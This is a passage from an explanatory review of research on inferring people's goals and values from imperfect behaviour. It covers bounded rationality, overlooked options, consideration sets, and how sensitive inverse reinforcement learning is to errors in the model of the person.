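Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge which gem the character wanted in ten mazes, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. The learner's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a learner that used the Boltzmann formula. In one maze, the character picked up a key and then turned back for another, and people correctly switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. The Boltzmann learner still rated yellow more likely, because it treated turning back as a fairly likely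 random error.

The new learner was also much faster, averaging 0.86 seconds per step in these mazes against the Boltzmann learner's 154 seconds. This partly explains its higher accuracy, because the Boltzmann learner often couldn't finish its calculations. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the Boltzmann learner the positions the character would visit in advance, it identified the right gem 80% of the time by three quarters of the way through, compared with 74% for the new learner without that help. On paths that five real people had taken through such mazes, the new learner was right 79% of the time at the same stage.

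*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two other kinds of mistake. A person may make a slip, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, or may briefly pursue the wrong goal. In the paper's second experiment, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and spells "paer" when trying to spell "pear". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack. A Boltzmann learner gave "reap" a higher probability than "pear", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

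The Boltzmann learner made a similar error in a gem maze. The character unlocked a door on the way to the red gem and was left without enough keys to finish. People, including those who could see that the plan would fail, concluded that the character wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann learner shifted towards inferring that the character wanted the yellow gem, because it was the only one the character could still reach.

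The full model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 across all the mazes, with 18 people, and 0.86 for the word puzzles, with 27 people. It fitted better overall than the alternatives, but simpler models did slightly better on slips in both experiments and on poor plans in the word puzzles. Alanqary and colleagues think the poor plans in the word puzzles added so few moves that random noise could explain them. A detailed model of planning therefore seems most useful when one bad decision affects many later actions.

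People could work out the goal without identifying the mistake. Alanqary and colleagues asked each person about the last two examples they had seen. People noticed 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% in the word puzzles, but they correctly identified slips in the word puzzles only 20% of the time.

Both studies gave the learner a short list of possible goals. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, instead had a model trained on images and text propose the goals, so that a robot arm could learn household tasks from one to three demonstrations. Their system writes each proposed goal as a short program, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A planner then checks how sensible the demonstration would have been for that goal. A detour, for example, is evidence of an intermediate aim only if a more direct route was available. After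 one demonstration, the system's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems without this check, and after three it was 28 points higher.

The system allows for inefficient plans and clumsy movements, but it rules out any goal that the demonstration failed to achieve. If someone tried to stand a spatula upright and it fell over, the system would reject the person's real goal. It handles inefficiency in a much richer setting than the gem mazes, but it can't learn from failure the way Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' learner can.

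### How much someone thinks

A learner could also estimate how far ahead each person plans. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, which applied this idea to chess, illustrates it with a character who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The character goes to the orange star when the route is obvious, but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even if it isn't longer. The Boltzmann formula can't explain this change because it accounts for how good each option is, but not how hard it is to find.

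The method averages over the possible amounts of thinking, b:

P(action) = Σ P(b | person) × P(action | values, b)

The learner can cover every b with one search instead of running a separate search for each, which would be slow. A search that looks 20 steps ahead starts by looking one step ahead, then two, and so on, so the learner can save the results along the way and get all 20 with no more computation than the longest search needs.

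In a test with simulated characters who looked between one and 20 steps ahead in a maze, the method recovered these limits almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The conditions were ideal because the characters planned exactly as the method assumed. With human chess players grouped by strength, the method predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for an existing model that adjusted a different aspect of the search.

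The inferred limits for chess players still made sense. Stronger players seemed to search further ahead, as did players facing stronger opponents. An assistant could use such estimates to decide when someone needs a hint. But the chess results don't show that the estimates improve value learning, because the method assumed that every player wanted to win.

### What a driver overlooks

People also simplify a problem before they start planning, by ignoring parts of it. A driver who is overtaking on a motorway pays attention to the cars in both lanes but can usually forget about one parked at the roadside. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer from a driver's route which things the driver tends to overlook. Their model assumes that the driver picks a set of objects C to pay attention to, then plans perfectly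 as if nothing else existed:

P(C) ∝ exp(true value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

Suppose that noticing a patch of ice between two traffic cones would improve the driver's plan by 4 units, and noticing another patch next to a parked car would improve it by 40. An unbiased driver notices the first patch with probability e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.95, since 4 − 1 = 3. If the driver has a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the exponent becomes −7 and the probability falls to 0.001. This biased driver still almost certainly notices the second patch, because 40 − 1 − 10 = 29. With a bias of −100, the driver would miss both.

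Banerjee and colleagues tested ordinary IRL on a driver like this. In a simple driving game, the driver gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone. Driving on ice didn't directly lose points, but the car had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. They simulated 100 trips by a driver biased against noticing ice (−10) and towards noticing cones (+10).

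The IRL learner had all the true rewards. To explain the driver's willingness to cross ice, it could add a bonus for driving on any ice and another for ice between cones. It could also adjust the amount of noise and how steeply the driver discounted the future. Even the best combination did not reproduce the driver's behaviour. The real driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

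This experiment tested only a small family of reward functions. A function with a separate bonus for every square and move might fit the routes much better, but it would still imply that the driver liked ice, when the driver just hadn't noticed it. The poor fit could be useful, because it might alert a designer to a problem with the behavioural model. In the lunch-shop example, by contrast, raising β could hide the naive learner's mistake.

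The new method estimated the biases of simulated drivers fairly well when it was given the rewards. Banerjee and colleagues created 1,000 drivers with different biases and gave the method 125 trips by each, spread over 25 layouts. Its estimates were accurate for biases about ice and cones, but less accurate for biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers pay attention to parked cars even when they are biased against doing so, so their routes show little evidence of the bias.

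They then used ten traffic scenes from a public collection of recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles moved as they had in real life, but a program drove the car under study and paid attention to only one other vehicle at a time. The learner could recover the program's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. These simulated drivers chose what to notice at the start of each trip and never changed, unlike real drivers, who shift their attention as they go. Banerjee and colleagues also leave for later work the harder problem of inferring rewards and attention together. In the ice example, a learner that didn't know the rewards would have to decide whether a driver who crosses ice likes it, doesn't mind the risk or hasn't seen it.

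### Limiting the size of mistakes

A learner might not need to know why people make mistakes if it knows how costly the mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the Boltzmann formula and ask designers to declare a limit ε for each demonstrator. The learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy

value of the best possible behaviour − value of the demonstrator's behaviour ≤ ε

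for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions, and people who know different things can be informative together even if none of them performs well.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the best route on foot. A learner that assumed everyone knew about all the portals could easily conclude that people wanted to avoid them. Kim and colleagues measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. The error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, who between them knew every portal. A standard method based on the Boltzmann formula barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it kept giving high rewards to whatever people did most often.

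A similar pattern appeared with a small language model that learned to judge arithmetic worked out with five software tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool correctly but made errors with the other four. With all five demonstrators, the new method preferred a fully correct answer to one with a single error 75% of the time. The Boltzmann-based method averaged 32% over groups of one to five demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

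The method works only if the declared limits are large enough. Suppose again that the woman goes to shop X every day because she thinks Y is closed, and that Y is worth one unit more to her. If the designers declare that she loses at most half a unit per lunch, the learner will rule out her true values. If they raise the limit to one unit, the learner will keep her true values, but it will also keep reward functions on which she likes X better. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the limits, and suggest starting with large ones and lowering them while checking the results. Designers can do that reliably only if they have other evidence of what people want.

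## What happens when the learner is wrong about the options a person had?

Kim and colleagues' portals were options that people didn't know they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a similar case in a supermarket that sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

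Freedman and colleagues describe the error with two choice sets. C_H contains the options the human really chose from, and C_R contains the options the robot, or learner, thinks she chose from. The human follows the Boltzmann formula for the options in C_H, but the learner updates its beliefs about her reward function r as though she had chosen from C_R:

P(r | c, C_R) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), summed over every c′ in C_R

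Here r(c) is how much she values c, the option she picked. A correct update would sum over C_H instead. If she picks something outside C_R, which the learner had ruled out, the learner can detect that its choice set is wrong and switch to some safe behaviour. It can't detect the error this way when her choice is in both sets.

Freedman and colleagues sort these cases by two criteria. The first is whether the person had the best option, meaning the one she would value most among the options she had and those the learner thought she had. The second is whether the learner left out options she had, added options she lacked, or did both. This gives five classes rather than six, because if the learner only left options out, the person must have had the best one.

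Freedman and colleagues tested the classes in four simulated grids, where a simulated person shows a route from one corner towards a goal in the opposite corner, and some squares contain lava. The learner knows that reaching the goal is worth 2, but has to infer how the person values lava and each extra step. They drew the choice sets at random, with 24 pairs for each class, and the person always picked the best route in C_H. They measured regret against a learner that knew C_H. Regret can be negative, because a wrong choice set sometimes leads to better behaviour by luck.

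| Did the person have the best option? | What the learner got wrong | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out options she had | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options she lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options she lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the learner's mistake often didn't change the value of the route it took. The high average in the bottom row comes from rare, very large losses. The worst was 24.7, more than twelve times the value of reaching the goal. When the person lacked the best option but the learner had only added options, the worst loss was 1.6.

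### Learning the opposite of the truth

To see where the large losses come from, suppose a person dislikes lava and notices only two routes, one crossing five patches of it and the other crossing four. She takes the route with four. The learner starts with even odds on whether each patch is worth −1 or +1 to her, and assumes β = 1. Its conclusion depends on which routes it thinks she considered:

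| Patches of lava on the routes in C_R | Probability that she dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 5 and 4 (correct) | 0.73 |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.27 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 0.05 |

If a learner wrongly assumes that a person who took a route with four patches of lava could have taken one with three, it infers that she probably likes lava. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person's route is both the longest and the one with the most lava among the options the learner assumes she had, so the learner infers that she wants a long walk through as much lava as possible. They found that the learner's beliefs move directly away from the truth when the person's choice is the worst of those assumed options.

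This usually takes both kinds of error. If C_R includes everything the person considered, it normally includes something worse that she turned down. The peanut shopper is an exception, because she noticed only one packet and turned nothing down. So is the woman who thought shop Y was closed. Even in other cases, including everything the person considered isn't complete protection. In the last row of the lava table, the learner includes both of her routes but also thinks she rejected four better ones.

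Freedman and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. The learner treats the goal as one feature of the grid, so its options also include a route that avoids the lava and ends somewhere else. The person doesn't think of that route, so she shows a long one that crosses lava. The learner is wrong about a single option, but its regret is 0.666, nearly three times the average for cases where the person lacked the best option and the learner's only mistake was to add options.

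### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about the choice set can cancel out. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, A and B. If a learner loses three units by assuming A when the truth is B, it gains three by assuming B when the truth is A. If the two situations are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. This is why the averages in the first two rows of the regret table are 0.04 and −0.04.

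These conditions are restrictive. The shopper would have bought the cheaper packet if she had noticed it, so her choice depends on which set of options she has. The theorem also requires learners to miss options people have as often as they include options people lack. A robot with a complete list of what the shop sells is much more likely to include options the shopper lacks.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large C_R, because it is less likely to leave out what the person rejected. However, they drew most of their choice sets at random, and they acknowledge that real people's aren't random. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) takes the opposite approach for people who control a robot by hand. Its method compares a demonstration only with movements the person could almost certainly have produced. It starts with the person's demonstrations, then adds the movements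 that would result from making small random changes to their inputs or holding the inputs roughly constant.

A small set seems easier to justify when the person may have missed something good. If every option in C_R was available to her, her choice was the best of them, apart from random error, so the learner can't mistake it for the worst. But the learner may learn little from a very small set, and it learns nothing if C_R contains only what she did.

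### Computers that buyers had never heard of

Economists call the options that someone actually weighs up a consideration set. Most of their models assume that buyers consider everything on sale. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, studied a market in which this was hardly possible, since the 15 largest firms introduced about 200 new computers a year. Goeree's model calculates the probability that a person buys computer j as

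Σ P(the person knows exactly the computers in S) × P(the person picks j from S)

summed over every set S that contains j. The second probability follows the Boltzmann formula. The first depends on how long each computer has been on sale, how heavily firms advertise it, and which newspapers, magazines and broadcasts the person follows. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra computer, so Goeree simulated a set for each person instead of adding them all up.

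Under the usual assumption that buyers know every product, the estimated typical markup (the part of the price above the cost of production) in 1998 was 5%. It was 19% when the model allowed for limited knowledge. The usual model also implied that a 1% rise in the price of one Compaq Presario would cut its market share by 29.5%, compared with 3.5% in the new model.

Goeree illustrates the difference with three firms that sell identical computers, each firm known to a different third of buyers. Each has a monopoly over its own third and can charge monopoly prices. An economist who assumes that every buyer knows all three computers sees buyers split among identical products, which the usual model can explain only by random differences in taste. The model then predicts that buyers would readily switch if one firm raised its price.

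A good product can also look bad when people don't know about it. Apple's PowerBook G3 had excellent reviews, and people considered it the fastest laptop in the world, but it sold few units because it was new and Apple's market share was low. The usual model accounted for the low sales with a low estimate of the laptop's unobserved quality. The new model's estimate was significantly higher, because it could attribute some of the low sales to people not knowing about the laptop.

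Goeree had no direct record of which computers people knew about, so used advertising as an indicator. But advertising may also make people like a product more, and Goeree tried a model in which it has this effect. One check compared each model's predictions about when firms would advertise computers in groups with what the firms did. About 8% of the group advertising contradicted this model, compared with 3% for the model in which advertising informs people. This is some evidence for the latter, but Goeree notes that a formal test between them would have needed further assumptions.

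### Working out what people considered from price changes

In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) found a way to estimate consideration sets without assuming whether advertising, price or anything else affects attention or taste. They look for a difference in how people respond to two price changes that should have the same effect.

Suppose 1,000 people have insurance plan A, and each year 100 of them compare it with plan B. At current prices, 20 switch. If B became $100 cheaper, 40 would switch. If A became $100 dearer instead, the difference in price would be the same, so 40 of the same 100 people would switch. But the higher bill might prompt another 100 people to compare the plans, and then 80 would switch. If everyone always compared the plans, the two price changes would have equal effects. The gap between 40 and 80 therefore indicates how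 much the price rise increased attention. In their simplest model, the relationship is

effect of A's price on B's share − effect of B's price on A's share = B's share × proportional change in attention

This gives only changes in attention. Finding its level requires a further assumption, such as that everyone would look if the price became extreme enough.

The researchers tested the method in an experiment where they knew which products each person could choose from. Each of 149 Yale students made 50 choices from random subsets of ten products, and expensive products appeared more often. When the researchers used the record of which products had been on the screen, they estimated that each extra dollar reduced the odds of choosing a product by about 16%. When they assumed that all ten products were always available, the estimate was 5%, because the frequent choices of expensive products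 made it look as if students didn't mind high prices. The new method, using only the choices and prices, gave 15% or 18%, depending on how the researchers fitted it.

The usual model even reversed some preferences. Students liked one rarely shown product better than the reference product, but the model put it far below. The new method put it above, although with a wide margin of error, because rarely shown products provide little evidence of how much people like them.

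Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, which provides insurance for prescription drugs to older Americans. People in their sample had about 12 plans to choose from, and 94% kept the plan they had the year before. Switching was almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a person's current plan as to the premiums of rival plans, which suggests that many people weren't comparing plans. The researchers estimated that only 15% looked beyond their current plan in a given year, and that people considered an average of 1.97 plans. Allowing for this changed what their choices implied:

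| | If people considered every plan | If attention was limited |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting used to a new plan | $1,224 | $287 |
| Attitude to financial risk | Seek it | Avoid it |
| Average benefit of moving people to the cheapest plan, with the right to move back | None | $46 |

Handel and Kolstad proposed the policy in the last row. The usual model implies that it would be useless because everyone would go back to their old plan. In the new model, 96% of those moved would stay in their new plan. The benefits are larger if the policy moves only the 24% of people who would save more than the cost of getting used to a new plan. They would gain $479 each on average. However, if being moved made everyone reconsider their options, moving all those who weren't already in the cheapest plan would leave people $25 worse off on average, because many would pick a worse plan.

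Nobody had tried the policy, so these are predictions. The researchers also couldn't check which plans people had considered, as they could in the experiment. They acknowledge that they might wrongly attribute people's different responses to the two kinds of price change to inattention if something else caused them.

### Movements and commands that people can't produce

Sometimes a person knows about a better option but can't carry it out. An operator using a joystick may be able to move a robot arm in only a few directions at a time and have to keep switching modes to use the others, so the demonstrations are slow and jerky. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* that a robot trained by imitation copies these movements, and that IRL can infer a reward function with the same limits built in.

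Their method rewards progress towards the goal, regardless of which movements the operator used. It gives each position in a demonstration a score of δ^n, where n is the number of steps left and δ is a number below 1. With δ = 0.9, a position ten steps from the end scores 0.35 and a position one step away scores 0.9. The robot earns a reward for moving to a position with a higher score.

The robot also needs scores for positions that the operator never visited. An earlier method pushed these scores towards zero, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead look for two positions on the robot's own path whose scores they trust, and give the positions between them intermediate scores. A real robot arm trained this way picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for one that imitated the operator.

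The method assumes that the operator reached the right goal and that the joystick caused the inefficiency. If the operator had taken a longer route on purpose, perhaps to keep the arm away from a glass, the robot might learn to take the shorter one.

Other people can't reliably produce the command they intend. Some wheelchair users with severe motor impairments steer by breathing through a straw, using a hard or soft sip or a hard or soft puff. Fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one signal into another. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, observe that assistive systems usually ignore how the user produced a signal. Their own system estimates the intended action a from the breath it measured, m:

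P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(m | i) × P(i | a)

The sum covers every breath i the user might have intended. P(i | a) describes how well the user remembers which breath goes with which action, and P(m | i) describes how often one breath comes out as another.

Suppose a soft puff moves the wheelchair forward and a hard puff switches modes. At this point on the route, there is a 90% chance that the user wants to move forward and a 10% chance that they want to switch modes. They know the commands, but 20% of their intended soft puffs come out hard, while 90% of their intended hard puffs come out hard. If the device measures a hard puff, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for moving forward and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for switching modes. The probability that the user wanted to move forward is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09), or about 0.67, even though they gave the command to switch modes.

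Ten people tested the system by steering a simulated robot. The system first learned each person's error rates by prompting them to produce specific breaths and measuring the result. When it corrected commands it classified as unintended, people finished more of the tasks, took less time and reported less mental effort. When it only blocked those commands, they took longer than with no help, probably because they had to stop and work out the right command.

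The system had the route each person was supposed to follow, so it could predict fairly well which command made sense next. A learner that had to infer the destination from the same commands would have much more trouble telling a slip from a change of plan. Measuring people's error rates separately would help, as it did when Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals to study players' beliefs about the controls.

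### Options proposed by a language model

When no shop catalogue or control panel lists the options, a learner could get them from a language model, as Chen and colleagues did in September 2026 for their stories about people sharing food and other things. The language model, Llama 3.3, read each story, the action that the pair took and the question that participants had to answer. It then proposed alternatives, usually two to four of them. In separate queries, it rated how well each action would satisfy the pair's goal, how much effort it would take and how much it would expose them to each other, for instance through shared saliva. The value of an action was

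a × desire × goal satisfaction − b × effort − c × exposure × (1 − intimacy)^γ

where a, b, c and γ are numbers fitted to participants' answers. The Boltzmann formula then gave the probability of the action compared with the short list of alternatives.

If two people in a formal relationship bite from the same burrito, one explanation is that they had no easy way to cut it. Participants inferred this more strongly for formal relationships than for close ones, and the combined model's inferences showed the same pattern. Across three pairs of experiments, the model's correlation with participants' average changes of opinion was between 0.987 and 0.991, against a reasonable maximum of about 0.997, estimated from how well participants agreed with one another. When Chen and colleagues fitted the parameters a, b, c and γ only to the stories about food, the correlation for stories about other things,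 such as sharing a bed or a secret, was still 0.977.

These figures are averages over 16 stories, which can hide errors about individual ones. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the model after seeing where its predictions were wrong, by giving more weight to alternatives relevant to the question. They didn't compare the language model's lists with alternatives people came up with themselves, and they told it to answer as an ordinary American adult, so the lists may not suit other cultures.

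A bigger limitation for learning values is that the lists contain the options an observer would think of, which may differ from those the person in the story had in mind. A language model given a description of the supermarket shelf would probably list the cheaper peanuts as an alternative, and the learner would again infer that the shopper had rejected them.

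## How wrong do the values get when the model of the person is slightly wrong?

An error about a single route made Freedman and colleagues' learner lose a third of the value of reaching the goal. Every behavioural model contains some error, so designers need to know which errors are dangerous and whether small errors have small effects.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a general way to find out. They write the person's real behaviour as a function g, which turns the true reward function R* into a policy. The learner assumes some other function, f. Given unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R_H that would have produced the same policy if f were right:

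f(R_H) = g(R*)

The learner's model tolerates the error if R_H is a good enough substitute for R*, whatever the person's true values are. Skalse and Abate try two standards for "good enough". The weaker requires R_H and R* to agree on which policies are best, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose a woman has three lunch shops to choose from. She goes to her favourite on 60% of days and, out of habit, to the nearer of the other two on 30% and the farther one on 10%. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann formula will identify her favourite correctly, which meets the weaker standard. But it will rank the nearer of the other two shops above the farther one because she goes there more often. If her favourite closed, an assistant using this ranking would order from the nearer shop, even if she liked the farther one much better.

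### What each model tolerates

Most IRL methods use one of three behavioural models, and Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors each one tolerates:

| Model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
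| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

The optimal model assumes that people always take the best action, so a learner that uses it mistakes any worse action for the best one and infers the wrong values.

As in the lunch example, a wrong β only rescales the inferred values. In a longer paper that combines their results, Skalse and Abate note that β can depend on the person's values, as it might if people choose more carefully when they care more. But β has to be the same for all of one person's choices. If she is careful in some situations and careless in others, the learner can still find her best policy but may rank the other policies incorrectly.

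The maximum-entropy model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for behaving as randomly as possible. This bonus captures a sensible kind of caution. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. The faster route works only if the traveller makes every connection, so someone who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer the direct train. The maximum-entropy model allows for this, but the Boltzmann model doesn't, because the Boltzmann model calculates each action's value as if the person will act perfectly from then on.

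### A one-point error in a belief

All three models need a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible result of each action. A person with a false belief plans with the wrong transition function. If the learner assumes that the person knows the truth, its model of the person is wrong even if its own knowledge of the world is perfect.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that almost no behavioural model tolerates a wrong transition function or discount rate, even by the weaker standard. But their test was all or nothing, so it could not distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a terrible one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a nearly correct transition function does not guarantee nearly correct values, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

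To do so, they needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the ranking of policies the same, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). It replaces each reward function with the smallest one that ranks policies in the same way, scales both to the same length, and takes half the distance between them:

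d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s(R) is the standardised version of R, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that scores all policies equally is 0.5 away from every function that doesn't.

This distance, d, also limits regret. If an assistant switches to a policy that scores at least as high as the old one under the inferred reward function, the most the person could lose is between L × d and U × d, as a fraction of the gap between their best and worst policies. L and U are positive constants for the environment.

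Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the transition function a person uses, it cannot guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 away from the person's true values. Two people with opposite values can behave identically if they share a false belief, so any reward function the learner infers from that behaviour will be at least 0.5 away from the true values of one of them.

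Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an action that has two possible results, whose probabilities differ slightly between the two transition functions. Suppose two patients can each have an operation or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The operation works 50% of the time, but both think it works 51% of the time.

| | Value if it works | Value if it fails | Expected value at 51% | Expected value at 50% |
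|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 5.9 | −4.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Patient B | 99 | −101 | 1 | −1 |

With β = 1, each patient chooses the operation with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.73. A learner that assumes they know the true success rate will conclude that the operation is worth 1 to both of them. For patient B it is really worth −1, so an assistant that arranged it would be choosing the worse of her two options. A smaller false belief can cause the same error. If the patients thought the success rate was 50.1%, the learner would make this mistake about someone who valued success at 999 and failure at −1,001.

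Larger errors can cause a reversal even when the stakes are lower. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a character moves around a grid and believes the floor is slippery, so that trying to step right is equally likely to move it straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose the character gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Its expected reward for trying to go right is (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1, the same as for a character who likes moving right. If the floor isn't slippery, every attempt succeeds, and the character gets −1 each time. A learner that knows the floor is dry, and assumes the character knows it too, will see it keep going right and infer that it likes moving straight right, when it actually dislikes it.

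A small error in the discount rate can cause similar trouble. Suppose a person counts a reward one step later at 90% of its value, while the learner assumes 91%. Adding a bonus of 180 to the first step of a plan and a penalty of 200 to the second doesn't affect the person's choice, because 180 − 0.90 × 200 = 0, so the learner can't tell from behaviour whether the bonus and penalty are part of the person's values. But by the learner's calculation they lower the plan's value by 2, which could change which plan it ranks best. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so an error of one percentage point would be easy to make.

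### How much the worst case matters

Patient B's values are extreme compared with the size of her decision, and the character on the grid has very unusual preferences. Skalse and Abate's analysis considers the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions like these rules out a guarantee, even if the learner would do well for almost everyone else.

Ruling out implausible values in advance might therefore help. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one event in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. In the 2024 paper, they add a probabilistic version. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the person's values belong to some limited set, and the learner looks there first. If the behavioural model tolerates the error for every reward function in that set, the learner will be close to the truth with at least 95% probability. Designers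 would still have to choose a set that contains the person's real values, and a set limited to mild preferences would leave out patient B's.

Skalse and Abate also study small errors in the observed behaviour, which are hard to avoid because learners see only a sample of what people do. If a woman likes shop X better than shop Y by 0.01, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that she will go to X on 50.25% of days. If she likes Y better by the same amount, it predicts 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the learner's conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't solve this problem. A function can contain large numbers that cancel out, as in the example of the bonus and penalty, and still express only a weak preference between policies.

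The woman would lose only 0.01 per lunch if an assistant ordered from the wrong shop. STARC still gives this mistake the maximum distance because it measures losses relative to what is at stake in the environment. This is reasonable if the assistant will only ever order lunch, but it can make a trivial mistake look as bad as a serious one.

Skalse and Abate prove in the combined paper that even when the learner's model of the person's behaviour is exactly right, the reward function it infers may rank policies in the opposite order from the person's true reward function if an assistant uses it in an environment with a slightly different transition function or discount rate. For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only in the environment where the learner observed the person.

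### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that the form of the reward function is known and that the learner only has to estimate some unknown numbers in it, θ. They measure the learner's mistake by the squared difference between its estimate and the true θ. To measure how wrong the behavioural model is, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single situation is

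D = Σ P(action | real person) × log [P(action | real person) / P(action | model)]

This is 0 if the model gives every action the right probability, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Like Skalse and Abate, they begin with a negative result. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model can still produce data that lead the learner to a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and people with a higher θ prefer higher numbers. One person has a θ close to 0 but hugely overestimates the value of a range of numbers next to 1. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But if the learner's only observation falls in that range, it will infer that θ is close to 1.

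Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. They then prove that under two assumptions, the error has a limit:

average of (estimated θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × average D

The average on the right covers the situations the person actually encounters. A better model that halves D also halves the limit on the squared error. The limit on the error itself falls more slowly, since cutting it to a tenth requires reducing D to a hundredth.

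The first assumption is that a single value of θ fits the person's behaviour best. The second is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least an amount c as θ changes, for both the real person and the model. Roughly, this means that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again at higher values. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a nine-square grid where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

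They also work out what this means for false beliefs. Let Δ be the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes and the true ones, for any action in any situation. Then

average D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

The limit is proportional to the size of the false belief, but it can be very loose. Hong and colleagues ran their experiments on grids with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98. If a person in these grids misjudges one probability by one percentage point, and another by the same amount in the opposite direction, Δ is 0.02 and the limit on D is 1,500, which is too high to rule anything out. The case for expecting small errors in practice therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

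### Grids and landings

In the grid experiments, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or try to reach a more distant goal worth 3. Some squares had lava that would trap them, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner estimated the value of the goal. It assumed that people knew the risk, but some underestimated it and so headed for the goal too readily. Others gave too little weight to future rewards and stopped early. In all three grids, the error in the estimate grew at most linearly with D.

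Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used. The landing pad could be anywhere in a continuous range of positions, and the learner had to infer which position the player was aiming for. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the spacecraft, and others were still learning to play.

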